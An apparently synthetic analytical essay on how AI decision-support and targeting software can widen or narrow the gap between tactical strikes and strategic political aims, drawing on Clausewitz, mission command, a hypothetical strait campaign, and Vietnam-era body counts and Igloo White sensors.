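# How automated systems can separate tactical action from strategic aims in military operations

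## How political aims are turned into military action

Governments use armed force to bring about political conditions, such as a border that holds or a sea route that merchant ships can use. Armed forces now use software to find targets, rank them and draft plans, often much faster than a human staff could. The software is directed at countable results, such as targets found or minutes saved, which do not necessarily add up to the political condition. Armies were winning battles in wars they went on to lose long before they had computers, so much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem is old.

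### War as an instrument of policy

Discussions of how policy directs war usually start with Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer in the Napoleonic wars whose unfinished book *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. He held that war is the continuation of policy by other means, and he compared war's relation to policy with language's relation to thought. *Logic and Grammar* (Saunders, 2020) explains the comparison in detail. In this comparison, war has a grammar, the rules of fighting that are dangerous for a commander to break, but no logic of its own. Policy gives the fighting its purpose and continues through the war and into the peace.

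Napoleon's Russian campaign of 1812 shows how military action can succeed without achieving its political aim. Napoleon had to keep advancing, in part to hold his political support in Paris, and he reached Moscow. But Tsar Alexander I refused to sue for peace, so the advance gained Napoleon nothing. Clausewitz, who drew much of his theory from such defeats, proposed that the commander-in-chief sit with the cabinet so that ministers would make policy with some knowledge of what war can and cannot achieve.

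Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff later in the century, held instead that policy must never interfere in the conduct of a war once it has begun. His view has an obvious appeal, since ministers rarely understand how to fight a war, but the German offensive of 1914 counts against it. Saunders cites the political scientist Jack Snyder, who argued that the plan was far too ambitious because, without civilian control, the planners hardened a doctrine that served the army's prestige and autonomy. Saunders still counts the episode in Clausewitz's favour, because the generals belonged to the political class and so helped to make policy. That reading makes the theory rather hard to refute, since any purpose that prevails will count as policy. It is safer to treat Clausewitz's claim as a standard for judging wars than as a description of how they go.

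### The levels of war, and one strait

Several layers of staff work between the cabinet that sets a political aim and the pilot who drops a bomb, and military doctrine sorts these layers into three levels. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) gives a typical account. At the strategic level, a government and its senior commanders relate ends (what they want to achieve) to ways and means (methods and resources). At the operational level, a headquarters plans campaigns, which are sets of operations meant to achieve a strategic objective. It can raise or lower a campaign's intensity by changing the number, type and location of tactical operations. At the tactical level, units plan and fight individual actions.

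The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that the levels blur in practice, and that political necessity sometimes leads the strategic level to direct a single tactical action, bypassing the operational level. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, a paper from the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, criticises the three-level model itself. The US Army added the operational level to its doctrine in 1982 only to link tactical actions to military objectives. The model later expanded to cover the link between tactics and national policy, and LeFever argues that it does this badly, partly because strategy now extends well beyond military matters. If so, the model is weakest at the strategic level, where military results have to be turned into political ones.

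Suppose a coastal state has begun firing missiles at merchant ships in a narrow strait, and a distant government decides to use force to keep the strait open to shipping. Keeping it open is the government's strategic aim, the political condition it wants to bring about. That condition depends on what people think as much as on what happens at sea. Shipowners must be willing to send crews, insurers must be willing to cover the voyages, and the coastal state must come to prefer leaving the ships alone.

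The campaign headquarters cannot order any of this, so it writes an objective that its forces can attain, which is to reduce the coastal state's ability to attack ships. This substitution is sensible because bombing can reduce that ability, but the objective no longer mentions the state's willingness to attack or the insurers.

Next the staff divides the objective into tasks. The air force must destroy the mobile missile launchers along the coast within thirty days, while the navy clears mines and escorts convoys. The orders leave out how much each task matters relative to the others. An air commander cannot tell from his order whether destroying the thirtieth launcher matters more than escorting one more convoy. He also cannot tell that the cabinet hopes to settle the war through certain officers of the coastal state's navy and would rather keep them alive and in their posts.

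At the lowest level, a political aim becomes an order for a single strike on one launcher, at one set of coordinates, at 2.40 in the morning. Aims are translated into orders this specific because a crew could not carry out anything much vaguer. But the order contains almost nothing about the aim, and the crew does not learn from it that talks open at noon.

Each translation also rests on a guess about cause and effect. The UK Ministry of Defence describes military strategy as creating a "theory of change" between the present and a desired future. In the strait, the theory is that fewer launchers will mean fewer attacks, that fewer attacks will reassure insurers, and that ships will return once insurers are reassured. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly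 observed data are lacking. Whether a bomb will wreck a launcher is a prediction of the first kind, but each step closer to the aim depends more on what other people decide.

### Intent and mission command

Armed forces have long known that orders lose their purpose as they pass down the chain of command. Their main remedy is commander's intent, which Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent* defines as the commander's clear and concise personal expression of the purpose of an operation. It still guides subordinates when events have overtaken the plan. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* says that leaders may deviate from the plan of attack if they still accomplish what their commander ultimately wants. In the strait, the intent might read, "We are striking launchers so that merchant ships will sail again." A pilot who finds the launcher parked beside a moored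 tanker can then infer that a strike that damages the tanker would work against that purpose.

The US Army's 1993 manual required officers to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that in training, company commanders issued lengthy guidance under the heading of intent, the distinction between purpose and plan became unclear, and their units performed their missions inadequately.

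Mission command is a way of commanding based on this device. The commander sets the purpose centrally, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition, which includes the phrase "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The paper rightly objects to the common paraphrase "centralised planning and decentralised execution". Subordinates execute under the Russian system of detailed orders too, so the paraphrase leaves out what distinguishes mission command, which is that subordinates also make decisions. Prussian generals developed the practice in the nineteenth century largely because armies had begun to move too fast, and over too great a distance, for one man to direct a battle.

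A commander's statement of intent can be short only because its readers already know a good deal. The UK Ministry of Defence says mission command requires trust, which grows only through shared experience, training and testing. According to Marine Corps University, how long the statement should be depends on how long the commander and his subordinates have worked together and on their collective operational experience. John Boyd, the American air force colonel whose theories of decision-making many Western armies adopted, thought the secret of the German system was what its officers left unsaid. A program that receives the same statement has only the background that its builders and users have supplied.

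### The kill chain and two kinds of measure

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. American airmen usually list six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the strait, a satellite image shows a vehicle under netting, an analyst fixes its position, and a drone follows the vehicle. An officer chooses a weapon and approves the strike, and an aircraft carries it out. Someone then studies the pictures to check whether the launcher was destroyed, but no step in the chain checks whether more ships sailed that week.

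Staffs therefore keep two kinds of measure. Measures of performance count what the force did, such as launchers struck, sorties flown and mines cleared. Measures of effectiveness show whether any of it changed the situation in the desired way. For the strait, these might be the number of merchant ships that pass each day or the price of insuring them. Performance figures arrive within hours and have one obvious cause, but effectiveness figures arrive late and have many possible causes. Ships might return because freight rates rose, for example.

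A badly chosen measure of effectiveness can also mislead. A campaign meant to reduce attacks on shipping in a strait might be judged by the number of attacks per week, but that number will fall to zero if every shipowner stays away, which would leave the strait effectively closed.

### What counts as a mismatch

Suppose that after thirty days the air force has destroyed all eighty of the launchers it knew of. The coastal state's leaders, now convinced that they are fighting for survival, send out fishing boats at night to lay mines faster than the navy can clear them. Insurers withdraw their cover and shipping stops. The air commander has photographs showing that he has done what his order required, and his headquarters tells him to search the coast for more launchers. This is a strategy-execution mismatch, in which tactical actions succeed by their own measures but either do not serve the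 strategic aim or damage it.

From outside, a bad strategy that is carried out well can look much like a mismatch between aim and action. If the cabinet had decided to open the strait by bombing the coastal state's capital, and the bombing had only stiffened resistance, the units would still have done what the government intended. The remedy would be a different strategy, whereas a mismatch requires repairing the link between the aim and the action. The boundary is not sharp, because the theory that fewer launchers would bring back the ships was also part of the strategy, and it was wrong. The strait is a mismatch because the campaign kept targeting launchers when the ships had visibly stopped, and the cabinet would presumably have chosen otherwise if someone had shown it these two facts together.

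Simple targeting errors are easier to distinguish. A crew that mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher and destroys it has failed at its task, whatever effect the strike has on the war. The error may badly damage the political aim, but it is visible at the tactical level.

Whether a strike is lawful is also a separate question from whether it serves the political aim. The law of armed conflict requires, among other things, that attackers distinguish military targets from civilians and that the expected civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It does not require that a strike help to win the war. Killing one of the naval officers through whom the cabinet hoped to negotiate could be entirely lawful and still ruin the campaign. An unlawful strike might advance the aim, at least for a time. Some strikes are both unlawful and self-defeating, but each of these has to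 be shown separately.

The definition also presupposes that there was an aim. The UK Ministry of Defence treats "selection and maintenance of the aim" as the master principle of war and a reference point for judging progress, but it accepts that uncertainty and political reality may prevent a government from settling on a single aim at the outset. Saunders, following the historian Hew Strachan, finds that the campaigns of the "war on terror" largely lacked clear political objectives. Without a clear aim, no one can show that a tactical action served or undermined it, and it makes little sense to blame the person or machine that carried out the action. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly calls misalignment between orders and results "first and foremost a human/human problem".

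### Systems that advise and systems that act

How software affects the translation of political aims into military action depends on which decisions people delegate to it, and the term "AI" is too broad to identify them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey military uses of AI in *Stop Saying "AI"* and argue that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another.

Decision support systems process data and recommend targets, options or plans to a person who decides. They date from the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train them on large volumes of data. Some only process intelligence. The American company Palantir, for instance, markets MetaConstellation, a platform that merges satellite, radar and other data. Palantir says the platform alerts users when conditions they have defined occur. Other systems nominate targets or propose courses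 of action, each a complete option for carrying out a task.

A second group of systems acts without further approval, but within limits that a person set beforehand. Once a sailor switches a ship's defensive gun to automatic, it fires at any object that approaches in a certain way. Wood and colleagues discuss drones that complete the final approach to a target alone after they lose contact with their operator. The danger is that such a system will meet a situation that the person who set its limits did not foresee.

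Systems with more latitude start from a goal and choose the steps toward it. Examples would be a weapon that ran a whole engagement by itself, or a program that picked a government's moves in a simulated crisis. The statement of the goal has to guide such a system as commander's intent guides people.

In the wars examined below, from Vietnam to the Iran war of 2026, the fielded systems mostly advise, and a person approves. The person holds the authority, but how much of the deciding they do can vary. An officer may spend an hour considering the strike on the launcher, with the schedule of the talks on his desk, or he may approve it in twenty seconds. Wood and colleagues list the known hazards of decision support, including automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it) and a possible weakening of strategic thinking. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence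 On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will follow recommendations with little scrutiny, so that decision support gradually becomes automation without any change in the rules.

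## Why faster systems can pull action away from aims

An officer who approves a strike in twenty seconds may still serve the government's aim if someone chose the right target for a good reason, so speed alone does not produce a mismatch. But software that finds and ranks targets could widen the gap between tactical action and strategic aim in at least five ways. Staff can pursue a high score instead of the aim, strikes can happen faster than leaders can review strategy, a filter can determine which options a commander sees, many small and sensible actions can add up to an effect nobody chose, and strategic results can arrive too late to correct the system. All five were possible when staffs kept their targets on index cards, and software mainly changes how many actions they can affect in a day.

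### Prediction and judgement

Several of these mechanisms depend on a distinction from economics between prediction and judgement. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning has lowered the cost of statistical prediction, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement. Prediction is of little use without them, and both are often lacking in war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by Goldfarb and Lindsay, defines prediction as filling in missing information from the data at hand. Working out whether the vehicle under the netting is a launcher, and where it will be tonight, is prediction. Judgement means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. In the strait, someone has to decide how much destroying one launcher is worth against the death of a naval officer with whom the cabinet hopes to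 negotiate. Better satellite pictures do not help with that decision, since it depends on what the government wants.

When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think that cheap predictions likewise create more occasions on which someone must decide what to do about them. Where people can state the payoffs in advance, one act of judgement will cover thousands of cases and a machine can apply it. Where they cannot, somebody has to judge each prediction as it comes. They sort military tasks accordingly:

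| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

This table covers targeting only as a task in which a machine with a clear goal and poor data hits the wrong thing. Whether headquarters should strike a correctly identified launcher is a strategic question that belongs at the table's bottom right. A staff that gives the software a fixed score for launchers treats this difficult judgement as a clearly defined one.

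The distinction between prediction and judgement is less clean than the table suggests. An ally's reaction to a strike can be predicted, though with great uncertainty, and only deciding how much that reaction matters requires judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay were also writing about systems that classify and forecast, before armed forces had language models that draft whole plans and give reasons for them. In a Georgia Tech release, Lindsay asked when people would automate judgement and whether parts of it would resist automation. Their argument still holds in that a government has to decide what it wants, even with a more capable model.

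### A score in place of the aim

A program cannot rank vehicles by how much destroying them would encourage merchant ships to sail, because no sensor records that. Its builders or users therefore rank by something in the data, such as the type of target or the certainty of the identification. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American commanders can now have software list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Such a ranking requires a definition of "strategic importance", whether from a person or from the model itself, and a commander in a hurry may read the ranking without asking what that definition is.

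In an invented example, a headquarters has a list of four possible strikes but only enough aircraft for two. Each strike has a military value and a strategic harm, measured in the same made-up units.

| Strike | Military value | Strategic cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Software that ranks the strikes by military value picks A and B. Their combined value is 17 and their combined cost is 13, so the government gains 4. Strike A has the highest military value, but it is also the only strike whose cost exceeds its value. Software that ranks by value minus cost picks B and C instead, and the government gains 13.

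The example assumes that someone can express military value and political damage in one unit, that the figures are right, and that the strikes do not affect one another. These assumptions are unlikely to hold in a real war. But the choice does not require precise figures. A drops out as soon as its political damage exceeds 3, so an adviser who guessed 5 and one who guessed 20 would both have kept it off the list. More accurate prediction of military value would not change the staff's choice, because a staff that knew for certain that A was worth 9 would still strike it, only with more confidence.

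In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) writes that two people advise a British commander on such a list. A legal adviser tells him whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser tells him whether it should. A lawful strike may anger a third party whose support is needed for a settlement, divide a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. Summers holds that no fixed rule resolves such questions. If he is right, nobody can rate the political harm of each strike once and leave the ratings unchanged, since strike A might rate 1 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, after talks have opened. The policy adviser also can't judge that harm against the cabinet's aim if the cabinet has never settled on one.

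### Strikes that outrun the review of strategy

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a headquarters can spend 100 hours a day reviewing targets. Each target gets two hours if there are 50 a day, six minutes if there are 1,000, and 72 seconds if there are 5,000. Two hours is long enough to telephone the foreign ministry. Six minutes may be enough to check the coordinates and the estimate of civilian harm, but in 72 seconds a reviewer can do little more than read the entry.

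The arithmetic holds only if the staff does not grow and divides its time evenly, and a sensible staff would divide it unevenly. If it gave 950 routine targets three minutes each, it would have about 52 hours left for the other 50, or roughly an hour each. But someone has to tell the routine targets from the delicate ones, and if the staff leaves that to the software, the problem of the score arises again.

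The US Air Force has a goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour, which Arquilla (2026) calculates in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* would leave under four seconds for each strike decision. That figure assumes officers take the cases one after another. A hundred officers working in parallel would have six minutes each, still too little time to consult the ministry. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 also warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

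Extra reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because they check each target against instructions from above, which change slowly. If the cabinet reconsiders the war every Monday, a force that strikes ten targets a day will carry out 70 strikes between meetings, while one that strikes 200 a day will carry out 1,400. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) quotes Boyd as writing that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole system loses its cohesion. Many officers nevertheless cite Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting as a reason to go faster.

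In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), the think tank's AI specialist Noah Sylvia observed that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. A headquarters could slow its strikes to give its government time to think, but this pressure discourages it from doing so.

Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will speed up war as a whole. They expect conflicts to drag on because opponents adapt and controversy grows over how each side uses force. Individual strikes can still be very fast, and a longer war gives a fast force more time to act on outdated instructions.

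### A filter in front of the commander

If a system detects 4,000 vehicles along a coast and displays the ten that rank highest, the commander can reject all ten. But he cannot choose an option that the display leaves out, which may include striking nothing until the talks are over. Johnson takes up the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that controlling which data reach decision-makers, without telling them what has been omitted, amounts to power over their "cognitive intake". Annett and Giordano (2026) make much the same criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, writing that as these systems spread through command networks, commanders apply their judgement to the system's priorities instead of to unfiltered data.

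Staff officers have always filtered the information that reaches generals, and they sometimes withhold reports for their own reasons. Automated filters differ from staff officers in what they can respond to. A staff officer who has heard a rumour of talks can add a note to the file on a target near the naval headquarters, even if nobody told him to look for such things. A program will flag that target only if something in its data or instructions causes it to. When every headquarters uses the same program, the same omission occurs in all of them.

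*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) opens with a scene it presents as a model of good filtering. A Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut looks at a clean display of enemy markers, each with a threat level and a confidence score. Software has worked through terabytes of drone footage, and the one alert that matters to him reports an armoured column halted three kilometres away. The system suggests an artillery staging point. He requests a strike, and moments later the ravine "flashes white". The captain is clearly better off than he would be with the raw footage. But his tactical task also closely matches the political aim of his war, since an invading column is nearly always worth stopping. In the strait, the same clean display would give an officer no reason to hold fire.

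People defer to machines more readily as a task becomes more demanding, hurried and stressful, according to studies that Johnson cites. So although they could check the data behind the display, they are less likely to do so when it matters most. A filter therefore has more influence over a reviewer with 72 seconds than over one with two hours.

### Small actions and their sum

Suppose each strike on a launcher in the strait kills four soldiers and blocks the coast road for a day. An officer who weighs that harm against the value of destroying the launcher will reasonably approve the strike, and so will the officer on the next shift. After eighty strikes, the coast is cut off from the capital, and the coastal state's leaders believe they are fighting for survival. Nobody decided to threaten their survival, because officers approved the strikes one at a time and nobody considered their combined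 effect.

Johnson builds a general argument on effects of this kind. He describes war as non-linear, meaning that its effects need not be proportional to their causes and do not simply add up, just as two medicines together can do far more than a double dose of one. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, he adds that accidents are hardest to manage in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for people to step in. People on the spot need some freedom to respond to complexity, but tight coupling requires central control, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Johnson concludes that confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects, because tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects".

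Most strikes on launchers will have no effect that a cabinet would notice, but some minor actions clearly could. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Even a correctly executed boarding might have caused a crisis with China.

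Johnson's conclusion can hold even if each action has only a small chance of such an error, as long as there are enough actions. Suppose that every strike carries a 0.1% chance of a strategically serious error, and that the errors are independent. The chance that *n* strikes include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 strikes and about 63% for 1,000. If better software cut the risk per strike to 0.01%, 1,000 strikes would still carry a risk of nearly 10%, about twice the risk from 50 strikes at the original rate.

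The assumption of independence is doubtful for software, because one flawed rule can affect every target the software applies it to. In the extreme case, all 1,000 strikes depend on the same rule, which has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of any error is then only 0.1%, but if the rule is wrong, all 1,000 strikes are errors. The average number of errors is one in either case, but a government would prepare very differently for a small chance of 1,000 errors than for a probable single error. The example also doesn't show whether people would have an error rate below 0.1%. Johnson does not measure this. His article is theoretical, and he presents it as a basis for later empirical work.

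### Results that arrive too late

After a strike, the system that the Arms Control Association describes can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Nothing comparable exists for the strategic aim. If a headquarters revised its target list every ten minutes but counted the ships in the strait once a week, it would make about 1,000 revisions between counts. Each revision would draw on reports of whether the last strike destroyed its launcher. A staff or program that learns from these reports will get better at destroying launchers, even if launchers are not what keeps the ships away.

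When the weekly count arrives, it is hard to learn from, because any of several hundred strikes might have changed it, or none of them. It is also partly out of date, because the opponent has adapted in the meantime. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a shrewd adversary will change the problem, as the coastal state did when it switched from missiles to fishing boats with mines.

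Some results take far longer than a week to appear. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) cite Afghanistan, where Western forces targeted the insurgency as it appeared in their data, on an industrial scale, without much reducing its ultimate ability to retake the country. This was proven only when the insurgents retook it. The example concerns databases and drones more than AI, and targeting was only part of that war, but better software would not have shortened the delay.

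### Targeting as a source of influence

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde suggest why a headquarters might not correct these problems even if it noticed them. They cite the historian Elting Morison's remark that military organisations are societies built around their prevailing weapons systems. In such a society, they argue, the targeting process may become mainly a way to exert influence, which may or may not coincide with victory over the enemy. The people who run the process help determine what counts as knowledge of the war, and so which weapons the force buys and how it fights.

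The military historian Martin van Creveld distinguishes efficiency, which saves time and labour, from efficacy, which achieves an objective of the war. A Swiss watch accurate to a fraction of a second is no use if its owner has set it three hours slow. A force can keep improving its efficiency indefinitely and can easily demonstrate the improvements to a minister. Efficacy is harder to demonstrate, and a branch whose budget depends on military value has little reason to fund research into costs.

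Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's best evidence is what happened to the Human Terrain Teams, which the United States and its allies sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to collect cultural knowledge for commanders. That knowledge did not fit the established ways of assembling intelligence, and the forces went back to surveillance and targeting. Another possible explanation is that the teams' advice was poor or came too late to use. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde also concede that what the forces lost may not have been crucial to victory. Their hypothesis about organisations is therefore plausible, but its support is rather thin so far. If it is true, better software will not close the gap between action and aims, because some of the people in charge have no strong interest in closing it.

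### How automation could narrow the gap

The opposing argument begins with how badly staffs do this work by hand. Matei and Reed describe planners who reconcile spreadsheets manually, systems that do not share data, and briefings that cannot keep up with the battle. They cite research that found more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They propose that software condense the many reports from the field and distil short guidance for the units below. In their view, this strengthens mission command, which has always depended on detailed reports going up and brief statements of purpose coming down.

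The strait example gives this argument considerable support. Within minutes of the cabinet's decision, software could flag every target near the naval officers whom the cabinet wants to spare. Unlike a tired watch officer, it would flag the five-thousandth target as reliably as the first. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this when they say that one judgement, fixed in advance, can govern many cases. Someone must still decide that strike A has a cost of 12, but after that no squadron need carry out the strike without knowing its cost.

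Automation could also give back the time that the 100 review-hours seem to take away. Staff officers who no longer search photographs for vehicles can ask whether the campaign is working. Matei and Reed cite public reports that preparing satellite imagery for strike recommendations once took twelve hours and now takes less than a minute. A program can keep the running total that no single officer keeps and warn someone when the fortieth road is blocked.

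Leaders might also learn of failure sooner, because such systems are good at combining facts from separate sources, such as the burning launchers and the stopped ships in the strait. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) lists greater awareness, real-time information sharing and better-informed decisions among the possible gains, but warns of significant risks. Even Johnson accepts that senior commanders would benefit from faster and richer information in both directions, including information about civilians. On this view, it is fair to compare automated systems with real headquarters, which have often followed poor measures and buried unwelcome reports without automation.

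Practitioners make bolder claims. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools allow "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and that people would always make the final decisions (Arab News, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, predicted in an interview that people would remember the war as the first large operation that AI had made "substantially more productive" (Small Wars Journal, *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). Productivity is a measure of performance, and a force can be highly productive while working through the wrong list of targets.

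The opposing case is weakest on how people will use the time and the view of the battle that they gain. Staff officers may use their free hours for strategy, or their commander may ask for more targets. Van Creveld thought that computers, which armed forces had introduced to handle a flood of information, had greatly added to it. A general with a live picture of the battle may use it to explain his purpose, or he may start directing platoons himself. Johnson calls generals who do the latter "tactical generals", and Matei and Reed acknowledge the temptation. Better software makes either outcome possible, so the disagreement is largely about how commanders and their staffs will behave.

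### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides of the argument expect a force with AI to find more targets and strike them sooner, so the number of targets and the speed of strikes cannot settle it. Victory or defeat cannot settle it either. The subtitle of Arquilla's essay states that strategic air power, even with AI, "failed yet again" against Iran. By that account, air power had also failed without AI, so the failure does not show what the software contributed.

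A more telling test would change the aim halfway through an exercise. The organisers could announce that talks had begun with the coastal state's navy, then count the hours until the target list changed and the strikes in the meantime that worked against the talks. A second staff would do the same exercise without the software. The organisers would need both counts, because a staff that makes ten such strikes a day and takes two days to change its list does less damage than one that makes 200 a day and changes its list in twelve hours. If automation really carries intent down the chain of command, the automated staff should change its list sooner and make fewer strikes that work against the talks.

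Records from real headquarters could show whether staff spend the time they save on judgement. The useful measures are how long reviewers spent on each target as the lists grew, and what share of proposals they refused on political rather than legal or technical grounds. A fall in political refusals could mean either that the software had learned to leave such targets out or that reviewers had stopped looking for them. An examiner could tell which by secretly adding some lawful but politically foolish targets to an exercise and seeing whether anyone rejected them.

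To test the claim about earlier warning, researchers need two dates from each campaign: when the first signs of strategic failure entered the system, and when leaders acted on them. If the interval does not shrink as the software improves, lack of information was not the main obstacle to acting sooner. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's hypothesis would gain support if money and promotions still depended on target counts after the measures of effectiveness had stopped improving.

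Armed forces may also differ too much for one answer to apply to all of them. *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, an article in The Conversation by a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, and that some organisations squander good technology while others make up for its weaknesses. If so, researchers should compare different headquarters that use the same software. They may find that it narrows the gap between action and aims in one and widens it in another.

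## Computer scores, sensors and body counts in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War the American armed forces counted almost everything they did, and enough of the data survives to show some of the effects. Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who was US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, surrounded himself with analysts trained in economics, operations research and computing. None of their systems used machine learning, but they turned parts of the war into numbers that commanders acted on.

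The economists Dell and Querubin (2017) write in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that the United States ultimately wanted a stable noncommunist state in South Vietnam that could survive without massive American help. South Vietnam's enemies were North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in the South.

### The body count

Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived in their own villages, so American planners could not tell who was winning from a front line on a map. They looked instead for a "crossover point", at which insurgent deaths and defections would exceed new recruits. Units in the field could count corpses after a fight but could not see how many people the insurgents were recruiting.

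The body count measures only one part of the change in an insurgency's size, so it can be high even while the insurgency grows. Suppose, for example, that in one month American units kill 1,000 insurgents, another 200 defect and 1,300 villagers join. The body count is 1,000, but the insurgency has grown by 100. If half of the dead were actually farmers rather than insurgents, it has grown by 600 with the same body count.

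Commanders also came to judge officers by the body count. Douglas Kinnard, an American general who served two tours in Vietnam, once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. "Well, brigade commanders aren't," the general replied, according to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). A colonel who wanted to keep his brigade would understand that he needed a higher count, which he could get by fighting more, exaggerating or counting civilians.

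In 1970 the US Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could open fire. He reported "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. That does not prove such violations were common, but Dell and Querubin cite a study of similar incentives in Colombia that found they led soldiers to kill civilians.

Kinnard retired, became a political scientist and in 1974 surveyed the generals who had run the war. According to Jones (2026), writing for the US Army War College, he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity, and 64%, or about 111, replied. He published the results in *The War Managers* in 1977. Of those who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compared enemy with American deaths, a misleading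 way to estimate progress. One general wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

The generals gave these opinions after the war had gone badly, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from it. A third of those Kinnard surveyed did not reply. Even if all of them had trusted the counts, 39% of the whole group would still have called the counts often inflated. The survey gives no estimate of how inflated they were. Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones reports.

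### Igloo White and the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. By 1966 McNamara no longer believed that bombing North Vietnam would stop this traffic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) reports that a Harvard law professor proposed a barrier across Vietnam and Laos as an alternative, and that a panel of university scientists called the Jasons recommended mines and electronic sensors for the roads in Laos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the barrier, but McNamara went ahead. The Marines began the section in Vietnam but never finished it. The section in Laos, where the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops, went into operation in late 1967 under the name Igloo White.

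Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Some hung in trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices. Others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibration. When a truck passed, the sensor sent out a radio signal too weak to reach the base, so an aircraft circling overhead day and night relayed it to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM mainframes there matched the signal to the sensor's position on an electronic map of the trail. Analysts had to distinguish trucks from wind, thunder and frogs. If sensors along a road went off in sequence, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be.

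An airborne command post then sent in strike aircraft, which could arrive within five minutes in favourable conditions. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors could only listen, so the crews used weapons that covered the whole zone where the trucks ought to be instead of aiming at a particular truck. The most effective truck hunters were AC-130 gunships, which carried their own sensors and mostly found their own targets. The North Vietnamese destroyed some of the sensors and tried to fool others by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees.

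In October 1966 McNamara estimated that the barrier would cost about $1 billion, but that figure covered the whole scheme, including the unfinished section in Vietnam, and not just Igloo White. Igloo White was expensive to run. About 400 Air Force personnel worked at the centre, the first relay aircraft carried crews of 17 or 18 on ten-hour flights, and the sensors' batteries ran down after a few weeks. The Air Force gave up one of the two leased mainframes and cut 155 posts to save money in 1970, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty 2005).

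### How many trucks

Truck counts, like the target counts of the Iran war in 2026, are measures of performance. The Air Force claimed 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. But such counts can also rise because more trucks are on the road. The published figures do not show how many of the claimed trucks Igloo White had found.

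Intelligence analysts in Washington thought that pilots overestimated their results, and they applied a discount. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) gives the formula:

effective losses = 75% of trucks reported destroyed + 25% of trucks reported damaged

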